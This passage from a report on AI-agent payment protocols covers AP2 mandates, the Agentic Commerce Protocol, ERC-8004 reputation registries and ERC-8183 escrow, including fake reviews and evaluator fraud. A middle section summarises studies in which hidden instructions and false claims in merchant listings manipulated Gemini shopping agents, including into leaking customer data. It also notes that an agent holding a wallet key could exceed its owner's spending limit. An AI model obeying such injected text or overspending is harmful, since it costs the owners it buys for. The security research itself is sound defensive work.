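AP2 does not depend on any particular payment method. Its published samples include an agent that pays through x402 while its owner is away, and a companion project connects x402 to the messaging system that AP2 agents use. According to the AP2 documentation, work to align AP2 and x402 is still under way.

In such a purchase, the mandate shows that the owner allowed the agent to spend up to, say, $5 with this merchant, and the x402 authorization moves the USDC. The USDC contract checks the payment signature but doesn't receive the mandate, so a limit in the mandate protects the owner only if whoever controls the wallet's key checks the mandate before signing. An agent that holds the key itself could skip this check and exceed the limit, unless the wallet's code enforces its own limits.

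### OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, along with a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. The protocol covers more of the purchase than AP2, including how an agent creates an order and how the merchant reports prices and delivery options. AP2 leaves those steps to other standards, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol.

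In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's original design, the buyer confirms the order, and a payment company then issues a token that only one merchant can charge, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. For the two tickets, the token might allow the ticket seller to charge up to $192 within the hour. This limits the damage from a stolen token or a dishonest charge, much as AP2's closed payment mandate does. Neither protocol puts the money in escrow. The main difference is that AP2 gives the merchant and the payment companies signed records that each can check, whereas a merchant using the Agentic Commerce Protocol relies more on the chat service and the payment company to have obtained the buyer's consent.

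### Tests against manipulation

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the mandates' limits to contain the damage. Researchers have since tested how much an attacker can do before anyone signs.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system on the first version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the agent ranked the products sensibly. In ten more, a merchant's description contained hidden instructions, and the agent ranked that merchant's product first every time. In six of those trials, its choice clearly contradicted the customer's request. In a third set of ten, a dishonest customer tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice.

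This was a small test of one model on one task, and the customer still had to approve the basket, so a first-place ranking did not guarantee a purchase. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They put misleading text into product listings and tried three kinds of attack on the samples' small Gemini models.

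| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment methods | 90% |
| The signed order differs from what the merchant displayed | 56% |
| A false claim about the products leads the agent to recommend a more expensive one | 73.3% |

These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had refined the attacks' wording against the same undefended system. The first attack also depends on a weakness in the sample credential provider, which answers requests about any customer. This attack reveals descriptions such as the last four digits of a card, and an ordinary access check would stop it.

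The third attack is harder to prevent because the merchant's text makes a claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued, rather than giving the agent an instruction it could refuse. The resulting order is accurate and every signature is valid. The attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded 73.3% of the time against one newer model, compared with 23.3% against the model it replaced. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other companies, so training can evidently help.

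These tests used the sample agent for owners who are present, which left the mandates' limits empty. It relies on the owner to inspect the order, but an owner who believes the cheaper product is gone has little reason to object. The sample agent for absent owners does set limits on the amount and the payee, but Louck and colleagues did not run the third attack against it.

A spending limit would cap the loss but not prevent it. Suppose the limit is $199.99, the cheapest acceptable pair of tickets costs $120, and a merchant's false claim leads the agent to buy a pair for $198. The purchase passes every check, and the owner overpays by $78. The most the owner could overpay under this limit is $79.99.

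The researchers propose comparing each order with the listing the agent saw. In their tests, this blocked the second attack without rejecting any honest orders. For the third attack, their system asks the owner to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products and the owner has set no budget. This leaves the decision with a person, who may be away.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 more broadly. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one of five setups. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built themselves, because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. The studies therefore show how sample systems fail, but not how often attackers have cheated real customers.

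### When an agent's agreement binds its owner

A mandate would also matter in court, where the first question is usually whether the agent's act counts as the owner's. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (2000) also protects such contracts, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

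That condition is easy to meet when an owner sets up an agent, gives it money and sends it shopping, but harder to meet when an intruder gave the instructions. The 1999 act lets a party prove who was behind an electronic record in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works. An AP2 mandate is well suited to such proof because it connects the agent's key to limits the owner approved.

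The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) addresses the question more directly. It is a template from the United Nations' trade-law commission and has no force until a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Two firms could presumably agree to treat a valid mandate as such a procedure.

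Under the model law, the other party also cannot rely on an action that the owner could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the owner did not expect it. A merchant who planted false claims to mislead shopping agents would be in a weak position under this rule. The owner would still need to prove what the agent had read, and the mandates do not contain the merchant's sales text.

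Singapore's highest court considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 left few offers on the market, and the exchange's software accepted offers from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the normal price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. The majority disagreed. Because B2C2's program only followed fixed rules, they looked at what its programmer had known, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. They held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades.

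Courts will find that reasoning harder to apply to language models. B2C2's programmer had written the extreme price into the software, so the court had a human decision to examine. The owner of a language-model agent may have had no belief about the offer the agent later accepted. A court could ask what the owner knew when setting the limits, or when the deal went through, but *Quoine* does not settle this.

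### Getting the money back

A court can't undo a transfer on a blockchain, but it can order a person to repay money or pay damages. In *Quoine*, the trial judge declined to order the exchange to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen sharply, and left B2C2 to claim damages. An owner whose agent overpays can try to recover the money if the seller deceived the agent or knew about the mistake. A seller who charged an absurd price in good faith has a better chance of keeping the money.

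The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives individuals a limited right to cancel a transaction when they make an error in dealing with someone else's program and the program offers no chance to correct it. That helps a person who types 20 instead of 2, but it does not clearly help someone whose own agent makes the error.

The owner can dispute a card charge, and the card issuer may reverse it without a lawsuit. A stablecoin payment has no equivalent procedure. The stablecoin's issuer may freeze the recipient's tokens, as Circle did in the Zama case, but a freeze does not return them to the payer. The owner usually has to persuade the recipient to send the money back or identify the recipient well enough to sue. A signed mandate shows who authorized the payment but not who controls the receiving account.

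## ERC-8004, public records of identity and reputation

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for publishing records of agents' identity and reputation. A buyer may never learn who controls a seller's account, so it has good reason to check the seller's record before paying. Agents register an identity, clients post reviews, and independent checkers can report whether an agent did its work correctly. The system holds no money and can't penalise anyone, so it helps to enforce a promise only if a bad record makes an agent lose future business, and so far the records have been too easy to fake to have that effect.

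### The three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004* on 13 August 2025 as an addition to Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. They wanted agents from different organisations to find and assess one another, with stronger checks for riskier work. Customer reviews might be enough for ordering a pizza, for example, but not for a medical diagnosis. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on other networks soon after. The validation registry did not launch with them.

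The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token's owner controls the agent's entry and can transfer the token to somebody else. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The owner can also name a wallet for payments, but must first prove control of the wallet with a signature.

Any account can post a review of an agent in the reputation registry, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A review is a number, positive or negative, with up to two tags for what it measures, such as uptime or response time. It can link to a file with a comment, details of the task and proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a review but not delete it, and anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the client got a refund.

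The validation registry is for independent checks of particular jobs. The agent's owner asks a named validator to check the work, for example by running it again, and the validator replies with a number from 0 to 100. The first draft of *ERC-8004* only announced these results, but a later draft stores them where other contracts can read them, so an escrow contract could pay when a validator approves.

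| Registry | Stored in the contract | Only linked |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The token, its owner, the file's address and the payment wallet | The file describing the agent and its services |
| Reputation | The reviewer, the number, the tags and any revocation | The comment, the task details and the proof of payment |
| Validation | The validator, the agent, the result and a digital fingerprint of the request | The work and the validator's evidence |

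The blockchain proves that an account posted a score, but not that the score is deserved. The contract never opens the linked files, so a review can cite a payment that did not happen. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a review from the day after the launch that gives an agent a score of 80 and comments, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The review mentions no job and includes no proof of payment.

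The drafts gave the reviewed agent some control over who could review it. Under the first, an agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. The later draft required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The function that developers now use, as listed by the infrastructure company Quicknode (2026), has neither the authorisation requirement nor the score limit. Agents can no longer stop dissatisfied clients from reviewing them, but people who never hired an agent can now review it. An owner can still praise their own agent through a second wallet, as they could under the drafts by having the agent authorise that wallet.

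### When a bad record deters cheating

Reputation deters cheating only if an agent can expect to lose more in future profit than it gains by cheating:

*d* × *L* > *G*

Here *G* is the gain from cheating, *L* is the future profit at stake and *d* is the probability that cheating leads to that loss.

Suppose a translation agent charges $10 in advance for a job that costs it $6, for a $4 profit. If it keeps the money and delivers nothing, it saves $6, so *G* is $6. After each job there is a 95% chance of another, which means an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 further jobs, worth $76 in profit. Cheating loses the agent money on average if the chance of losing those jobs as a result is more than about 8%.

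If a client pays $300 in advance for a job that costs the agent $180 to do, the agent gains $180 by keeping the money and not doing the work. That is more than the $76 it would lose even if it were certain to be exposed. A good record on small jobs is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a large one.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can't start again under a new identity. If it can, *L* is only the difference in value between the old identity and the new one, plus the cost of setting up the new one. Suppose the agent can win back clients by doing its first five jobs at cost under a new name. It then gives up about $17 in expected profit instead of $76, and stealing the payment for a $30 job that costs $18 to do becomes worthwhile.

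Purchased reviews weaken the deterrent further. If an agent can immediately buy a good score for a new identity, that identity is worth as much as the old one, and cheating costs only the price of the reviews and the registration. When that is a few cents, the agent gains by cheating on a $10 job even if every client reports it. Fake bad reviews also weaken the deterrent, because an honest agent that may lose its business to a rival's false reviews has less reason to stay honest.

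Because the identity token is transferable, an owner who plans to quit can sell the agent's identity along with its reviews. The prospect of a sale gives the owner a reason to protect the record until then, but the buyer may want to use it only to commit one large theft. The transfer remains visible on the blockchain, so clients could treat a recent sale as a warning.

Owners usually care about future profit, while the models' own responses to reputation are a matter for experiments with games.

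### What the registrations represent

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on three networks up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
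| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the listed services as live, but the percentages count any service that a valid file declares, whether or not it works. The number of working agents is probably lower. ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents, reported in October 2026 that only 683 of the 2,579 hosts it contacted had responded.

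Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half of that chain's total. Another 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same description of a trading agent. Bulk registration can be legitimate, since a platform may register identities for its customers. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. An entry with no file may also be a name reserved for later, but most owners who added a file after registering did so within a day.

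Shen and colleagues distinguish two ways of inflating the number of registered agents. In one, many wallets register one agent each, perhaps hoping to qualify for free tokens. In the other, a few wallets register dozens each. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, found that about 95% of agents registered on Ethereum had never had a reviewer by 9 June 2026. One reply suggested that agents may build trust away from the blockchain, where this method can't detect it. OB-David agreed that Ethereum might be unrepresentative because of its high fees. But *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little sign of use.

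### How far to trust the Sybil flags

Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs while posing as independent users. To find them, Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first sent each reviewer the network's currency. They repeated this step for each funder in turn and flagged reviewers whose trails led to a common source. They did not count smart contracts as funders.

A common funding source is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove deception. Ling and colleagues excluded exchanges for x402 payments, but Xiong and colleagues do not mention doing so, so the flagged reviewers may include unrelated customers of the same exchange. A company might also use several wallets to test agents honestly and publish the results. The flagged percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers with linked funding than as the share who are fake.

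The method can also miss fake reviewers. In one of the clearest cases, an operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The method doesn't count contracts as funders, so it would miss this group. The researchers found it only by tracing the operator behind the contract.

The reviewers' behaviour supports many of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews on that network. Almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. This looks automated, though a promoter would presumably have given higher scores. For agents that also had unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and lowered it by 11 on Ethereum. The flagged reviews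 on Ethereum therefore look more like promotion, especially since they affected 81% of the reviewed agents that offered services.

Few reviewers gave evidence of having used an agent. At least 98.7% of reviews on each network included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent USDC with the kind of signed authorization that x402 uses. The others might have paid another way or received a free service, but the record contains no evidence of either.

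Proof of payment did not identify the independent reviewers either. Of the 770 reviews on Base that claimed to include it, 92.6% came from flagged accounts, the same share as for reviews with no evidence. Some of these payments were real. In 669 reviews, the file included the one-time number of an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into the shared escrow contract of Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, which is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol. But an agent's owner can also make a real payment, and loses only the fees if the money comes back.

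### What it costs to move a score

An agent's reviews often measure different things, so averaging them, the simplest way to use the registry, can be misleading. One tag on Base records revenue in dollars, with values up to 4,971. An agent with two ratings of 90 and reported revenue of $1,600 would have an average score of 593. Separating reviews by tag helps only partly, because reviewers use the same tag differently. Under the "review" tag on Ethereum, some score out of 5 and others out of 100.

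The contract also accepts extremely large positive and negative numbers. To move an average of *m* over *n* reviews to a target *τ*, an attacker can post one review with the value

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. A single review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Buyers could ignore numbers outside the range from 0 to 100. To raise an average of *m* over *n* reviews to *τ*, an attacker would then need *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) reviews of 100, rounded up. For an agent with four reviews averaging 80, reaching 90 takes four more. Using only tags that seemed to follow this scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one, so the median cost in the table is the network fee for a single review. Ruining a score also takes one review if extreme numbers count, but may take several if they don't.

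The potential gains are also small. Among agents on Base that had received identifiable x402 payments, the median total received was $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a review, but few people would go to much trouble for it. The study does not establish that manipulated scores have cost anyone money.

These attacks work on buyers who average every review. The standard warns against averaging them all, and its summary function requires the buyer to specify which reviewers to include. A buyer with trusted reviewers can ignore the rest. A new buyer first has to decide which reviewers to trust, which is much the same problem as deciding which agents to trust.

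### Proposed repairs and the proposers' position

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. Each would make manipulation harder, but none would be enough alone.

| Recommended change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Use one standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail | A script can keep a useless service online |
| Give each tag a unit and a range that the contract enforces | Fake reviews can stay within the range |
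| Replace the average with a median or similar measure, and cap each reviewer's influence | An attacker can use more wallets |
| Tie each review to a payment or a confirmed task | Owners can pay their own agents |
| Make influence expensive, through deposits or by weighting reviews by payment | Somebody has to decide which reviews are false, and large payments can also be circular |
| Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap each group | Attackers can fund wallets separately, while strangers may share a source |

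The median offers limited protection against fake reviews because most agents have few reviews. Reviewed agents average two reviews on Ethereum and about four on Base. Three fake reviews are enough to control the median of an agent with two honest ones.

The researchers sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper in response to the proposers' comments, which it does not reproduce. The proposers had already acknowledged in Ethereum's later draft that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. They see the protocol's role as making reviews public in a common format, and they expect others to build systems that assess the reviewers. This division of labour is reasonable, but buyers then have to trust the services that handle enforcement.

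One proposal in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread would treat a score as meaningful only if it came from more than ten distinct reviewers and the number of distinct reviewers was over 30% of the number of reviews. An agent's owner on Base could meet both conditions by posting reviews from 11 new wallets, for about three cents in review fees.

Separate registries on each network make it easier to escape a bad record. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two networks were essentially unrelated. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes giving each agent a single identity and a combined score. Xiong and colleagues would secure the individual registries first, because a combined score would let fake reviews from the weakest network affect all the others.

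### Since May 2026

The registries have kept growing. ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations in October 2026, of which 22% had a readable description file. Ten addresses had written 42% of the 735,701 reviews, and about 81% of reviewed agents had only one reviewer. The May study covered only three networks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these, but the newer figures don't suggest that reviewing has become more independent.

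The validation registry has made less progress. Live Bitcoin News reported at the launch that it was still under technical review. In April, a contract list from Quicknode (2026) showed it on test networks, with main-network deployment pending. Xiong and colleagues found no main-network deployment by mid-May. When the standard's official code repository added the 0G network on 11 June, 0G Labs (2026) named only the identity and reputation registries in its announcement.

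Developers are building tools for validation. The AgentChain project has tested a connection between the registry and its own dispute system, according to the *ERC-8004* thread. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would give groups of validators a common interface, so that agents don't need different software for each group.

Another approach is to limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting a false score. *AgentValve* (October 2026) points out that the protocol sets no such limit and proposes a way to restrict the payments that fake reputation can put at risk. A wallet with a $5 cap per payment gives cruder protection, since it blocks a $300 payment even to a seller with a perfect score.

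An agent can also put up its own money as a deposit. AgentBond, a system its developer described in the *ERC-8004* thread and deployed on a test network, requires an agent to lock up USDC before it accepts a job. If the client complains and two of three reviewers agree, the client receives the deposit. The agent then risks losing the deposit as well as future business. For the $300 translation that costs $180, a $200 deposit would deter an agent that never expected another job, provided the reviewers detected cheating more than 90% of the time.

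## ERC-8183, escrow for jobs between agents

ERC-8183 is a draft Ethereum standard for hiring an agent through escrow. The client locks the payment in a smart contract before the work begins, and the contract pays the provider if a third party, the evaluator, approves the result. This prevents the provider from taking the money without doing the work, and the client from withdrawing it once the work is done. But both sides depend on the evaluator, whose decision is final. If the evaluator never decides, the payment goes back to the client.

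### Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol

The design comes from Virtuals, which runs a platform for building and launching agents. Its chief executive, Jansen Teng, founded the company with university classmates as a venture studio for games and technology, according to Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is in pursuit of a true Agent-to-Agent Economy*.

On 3 July 2025, Virtuals opened a public beta of its Agent Commerce Protocol. An agent named Butler passed users' requests to specialist agents, which did research, made trades and retrieved data, according to the investment firm RockawayX. The research firm Four Pillars listed more ambitious uses, including a hedge fund and a media company run by groups of agents.

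Delphi Digital, another research firm, divides each job into four phases:

1. **Request.** One agent proposes a task, and the two sides verify each other's identity.
2. **Negotiation.** They agree on the price, the deadline and what counts as success, and record the terms on the blockchain.
3. **Transaction.** A smart contract holds the client's money while the provider works.
4. **Evaluation.** An evaluator agent checks the work before the contract releases the money.

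Delphi Digital calls the evaluators independent. But the operators of Sentinel, a service that has scored agents on this marketplace since February 2026, wrote in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread that Virtuals itself handled job acceptance, delivery checks and payment release.

Virtuals reports 1.77 million completed jobs and $470 million in "agent GDP" by February 2026, according to Vaughn's *The Machine as Buyer* (2026). Own Your Mind gives the agent GDP as $479 million. Both note that nobody has independently verified these numbers. Vaughn's figures work out to about $266 per job, which seems high for research and data, so the total may include money that agents traded for clients as well as fees. Virtuals also pays $1 million a month in incentives to agents that earn revenue, which Vaughn notes can make it profitable to simulate sales.

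### The states of a job

According to Ethernal, Virtuals approached Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, about turning its system into a neutral standard. The result was *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which is dated 25 February 2026 and was still a draft in late November. It calls its design the "Agentic Commerce Protocol", which is unrelated to OpenAI and Stripe's checkout standard of the same name.

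The client creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of one evaluator. The evaluator can be a person, an agent, another smart contract or the client itself. The contract implements the job as a state machine, so the job is always in one of six states and can change state only in the ways listed here.

| Change of state | Who can trigger it | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
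| Open to funded | Client | From the client into escrow |
| Open to rejected | Client | Nowhere, since escrow is empty |
| Funded to submitted | Provider | It stays in escrow |
| Funded to rejected | Evaluator | Back to the client |
| Funded to expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Back to the client |
| Submitted to completed | Evaluator | To the provider, minus any fees |
| Submitted to rejected | Evaluator | Back to the client |
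| Submitted to expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Back to the client |

Funding the job commits the client to paying if the evaluator approves before anyone claims a refund. The provider makes no matching commitment. It puts up no deposit, so it loses only the job if it never submits anything.

If the evaluator never acts, the provider isn't paid, even if it submitted perfect work on time. The escrow refunds the client only when somebody requests it. The code published with the standard doesn't check the deadline when the evaluator approves, so a late approval still pays the provider if it arrives before the refund request. Sun, Xiong and colleagues tested this in October 2026 for *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for agent economies, by running the unchanged escrow code on a local blockchain. The provider was paid in eight of 12 late cases, and in the other four the refund came first.

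### A $10 job with three endings

Suppose the translation agent charges $10 for a job that costs it $6, and the platform and the evaluator each take 5% of the payment. The standard allows a platform fee, and the published code adds an evaluator fee. The contract deducts both only when the evaluator approves.

| | Accepted | Rejected after submission | Expired after submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $10 | $0 | $0 |
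| Platform receives | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Evaluator receives | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Provider receives | $9 | $0 | $0 |
| Provider's profit or loss | +$3 | −$6 | −$6 |

In all three paths, the client first locks $10. The provider then translates the document and submits a reference to the finished file, such as its digital fingerprint. If the evaluator approves, the contract divides the $10 as shown.

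If the evaluator rejects the translation, the client gets the $10 back. The contract has no control over the file, so a client who has already received it keeps both the translation and the money. The provider can reduce this risk by showing the file only to the evaluator, if the evaluator is not the client.

Expiry has the same financial result, though nobody has judged the work. This is fair if the provider never submitted a translation, because it did nothing and the client has lost only time. If the provider did submit one, it loses $6 because someone else failed to act.

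The inaction need not be deliberate. Sun and colleagues had 14 language models, individually and in two panels, judge answers to 120 requests, then passed their decisions through the escrow. Of the 1,920 resulting jobs, 232 expired because the evaluator gave no usable decision. Reading the models' output more leniently produced decisions in 91 of these jobs and payments in 67, but 40 of the 67 payments went to answers that human raters had scored as unhelpful. If 12% of the translation agent's jobs expired like this and the evaluator approved the rest, the agent's average profit would fall from $3 to $1.92.

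The fees give the evaluator another reason to approve, since it earns 50 cents for accepting the translation and nothing for rejecting it. The developer Bakugo32, whose Agent Settlement Protocol implements a version of the standard, argued in the *ERC-8183* thread that checking the work takes the same effort whatever the verdict, and proposed charging the fee on rejections too. The first version of that fee was too small to cover costs reliably, because on a $5 job the evaluator would have received 2 cents, while the network charged 1 to 5 cents for the transaction. The project moved to a fixed fee in May.

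### One evaluator with the final say

The standard has no dispute stage. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject anything, and recommend reputation checks or deposits for valuable jobs. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the escrow paid for all 12 incorrect submissions and for only eight of 16 correct ones. The researchers scripted the evaluator's behaviour, so these results show that the contract follows the evaluator's decision even when that decision is plainly wrong, but they do not estimate how often evaluators fail.

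The most serious objections concern who the evaluator is. In the *ERC-8183* thread, a contributor to a proposed insurance standard for agents described two kinds of fraud. In the first, the provider secretly controls the evaluator, approves its own empty delivery and collects the money. Because the client chooses the evaluator, the provider has to steer the client towards the one it controls, perhaps with fake reviews. In the second, the client names itself as evaluator, receives good work and rejects it. The contract can check that two addresses differ, but not that they belong to different people. An April 2026 survey of security in agent commerce, also titled *SoK*, adds bribery and the insertion of a malicious evaluator during assignment.

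The contributor suggested an optional arbitrator above the evaluator and a shared way for contracts to check whether two parties seem independent. Bakugo32 instead proposed drawing the evaluator at random from people who have put up deposits, as the Agent Settlement Protocol already does. The client then can't appoint itself as evaluator, and a dishonest provider has to wait until the draw selects its accomplice.

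A provider may still profit by waiting for an accomplice to be drawn as evaluator. The system draws the evaluator when the client funds the job, before the provider has done any work. If the accomplice holds 5% of the deposits, it will be drawn for about one job in 20. The provider can do honest work on the other 19 and deliver nothing on that one, which the accomplice then approves. Taking away the accomplice's deposit would deter this only if somebody could show that the approval was wrong.

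Since the evaluator can be a smart contract, developers can add a panel or an appeal without changing the standard. In the ERC-8183 thread, the developer of AgentBond, the deposit system from the previous section, proposed settling disputed jobs by the agreement of two out of three reviewers. Any such process has to finish before somebody claims a refund, so a job that allows a week-long appeal needs a deadline more than a week after delivery.

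#### Revisions and abstentions

Another developer, who works on an escrow system called Alkahest, objected to making rejection final when a small revision might fix the work. The standard's team replied in the *ERC-8183* thread that the provider can get feedback and revise before submitting, and that submission means "this is my best work". They considered hiring a different provider after a rejection to be a new job. Getting feedback before submission works when the client and the provider are willing to talk, but the contract doesn't require the client to give it.

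Evaluators also have no way to abstain. This mattered in the third test job on the Agent Settlement Protocol. The evaluator's software gave the provider's account 58 out of 100, a D, and marked its confidence as "insufficient" because the account had no transaction history. A D normally meant rejection, but the evaluator approved the job, explaining in the *ERC-8183* thread that it would be wrong to reject on a verdict marked as insufficiently confident. The same doubt applied to approval, which sent the money to the provider. Bakugo32 later asked in the same thread whether the standard should have a third option, since an evaluator that lets a job expire on that system risks losing part of its deposit.

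### Paying without an evaluator

An early reader asked in the *ERC-8183* thread why a satisfied client can't release the money itself, which would be quicker and more private. The reply was that it can, if it is also the evaluator. But that role also lets the client reject the work, and even cancel a funded job while the provider is still working, so the escrow no longer protects the provider.

Allowing the client to approve but not reject would avoid this problem, because the client could only give away its own money. The standard has no such rule, but an evaluator contract could implement it by approving a job when either the client or an independent reviewer signs.

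A more fundamental criticism in the same thread was that payment should be the default, because most work in a healthy market is acceptable. The contract could pay the provider after a waiting period unless the client objected, but a client who failed to check the work would then pay even for an empty file. BNB Chain's *Networks & Contracts* lists a contract called OptimisticPolicy, which may work this way, since "optimistic" blockchain systems usually accept a result unless somebody challenges it in time.

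The critic also thought the standard should simply be called escrow, because nothing in it is specific to agents. That seems right as a description of the code, which treats human and AI clients identically.

### Hooks

A hook is an optional contract that runs extra code before and after most steps of a job. It can block a step or undo it. A client might use one to refuse providers with poor reputations, or to check that the chosen provider signed a bid at the agreed price. No hook can block the refund after the deadline.

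This exception protects the client but puts the provider at risk, because the client chooses the hook and could choose one that blocks every approval. The evaluator's attempt to approve good work would then fail, and the client would collect a refund after the deadline. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to check their hooks, but here the provider needs to check. The published code reduces this risk by allowing only hooks that an administrator has approved.

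One of the standard's examples shows how hard it is to add features safely. A client hires an agent to exchange one token for another and pays a small fee through the escrow. The hook separately sends the provider the money to be exchanged, say $1,000. The provider must deposit the new tokens before it can submit the job, and the client receives them when the evaluator approves. But if the evaluator rejects the job, the hook returns the new tokens to the provider, while the escrow returns only the fee to the client. As written, the example leaves the client without its $1,000. A provider that took the $1,000 and never submitted the job would also keep the money.

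### Jobs with several stages

The contract releases the whole payment at once, which suits a short job such as a translation better than one that lasts months. A commenter in the *ERC-8183* thread gave the example of an agent that makes an investment for a client, followed by a later job to check whether the investment met the promised terms and close it. The commenter wanted the standard to link the two jobs and keep the same parties in both. Sentinel's operators, who already sell a two-stage service as two separate jobs, preferred an optional extension that would keep the core contract simple.

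Stages would also limit the provider's losses. If a $300 translation costs $180 to produce, the provider loses $180 when the finished work is wrongly rejected. If the job were split into ten equal stages, with a decision after each, the provider would lose $18 before it could stop work. A client can already create ten separate $30 jobs, but funding the first doesn't commit it to funding the second.

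In *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, the cryptocurrency company OKX announces that it is joining as a co-author and adding two kinds of partial payment, one for frequent small sums and one for milestones that somebody must approve. In late November the standard still listed only its four original authors and did not include partial payments.

### Who can change the escrow

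The published code differs from the text of the standard in ways that affect both the client and the provider. According to the text, the client states the price it expects when it funds the job, and the contract refuses the payment if the price has changed. The code omits this check and lets only the provider set the price. A provider could raise the price from $10 to $100 just before the client's payment went through. The contract would take $100 if the client's token allowance permitted it, so a careful client would approve an allowance of exactly $10.

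The code also lets an administrator replace the contract's rules and change its fees. The contract applies the rates in force when the evaluator approves, so raising the combined fees to 100% during a job would leave the provider with nothing. Anyone can deploy a version without these powers, but a provider has to check which version its client is using.

A freeze like the one in the Zama case would also stop every payment, because the published contract keeps the money for all its jobs in one place. Deadlines would keep running, so a provider whose deadline passed during the freeze could lose the payment to a refund request once the freeze ended.

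### Deployments and use

World Chain, a network that verifies its users are human, announced on 19 March 2026 that it was adopting the standard. Jobs there can require a verified human as client or evaluator, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* (2026). By 3 April, BlockEden.xyz (2026) was reporting live deployments on Arbitrum, BNB Chain and the XRP Ledger. BNB Chain lists its test and main networks as supported, and Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes a service there that chooses evaluators by their registered skills.

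Some time after the April report, the team behind the Agent Settlement Protocol welcomed a system by the developer of CardZero to the *ERC-8183* thread as the first production deployment it knew of. The team's own first three jobs, one rejected and two completed, ran on a test network. The team explained in the same thread that in May it redeployed on the test network with imitation USDC and began preparing for an outside security audit.

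No independent count of completed ERC-8183 jobs, disputes or losses appears to exist as of December 2026. The contracts publicly record completions, rejections and expiries, so anyone could count those. The count would leave out disputes, because the standard has no stage for them. It would also miss many losses because, as Sun and colleagues point out, an approval can leave the same record whether the work was good or bad. Completions would be as easy to fake as x402 payments, since one owner could act as client, provider and evaluator through three accounts.

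## How anyone can confirm that the work was delivered

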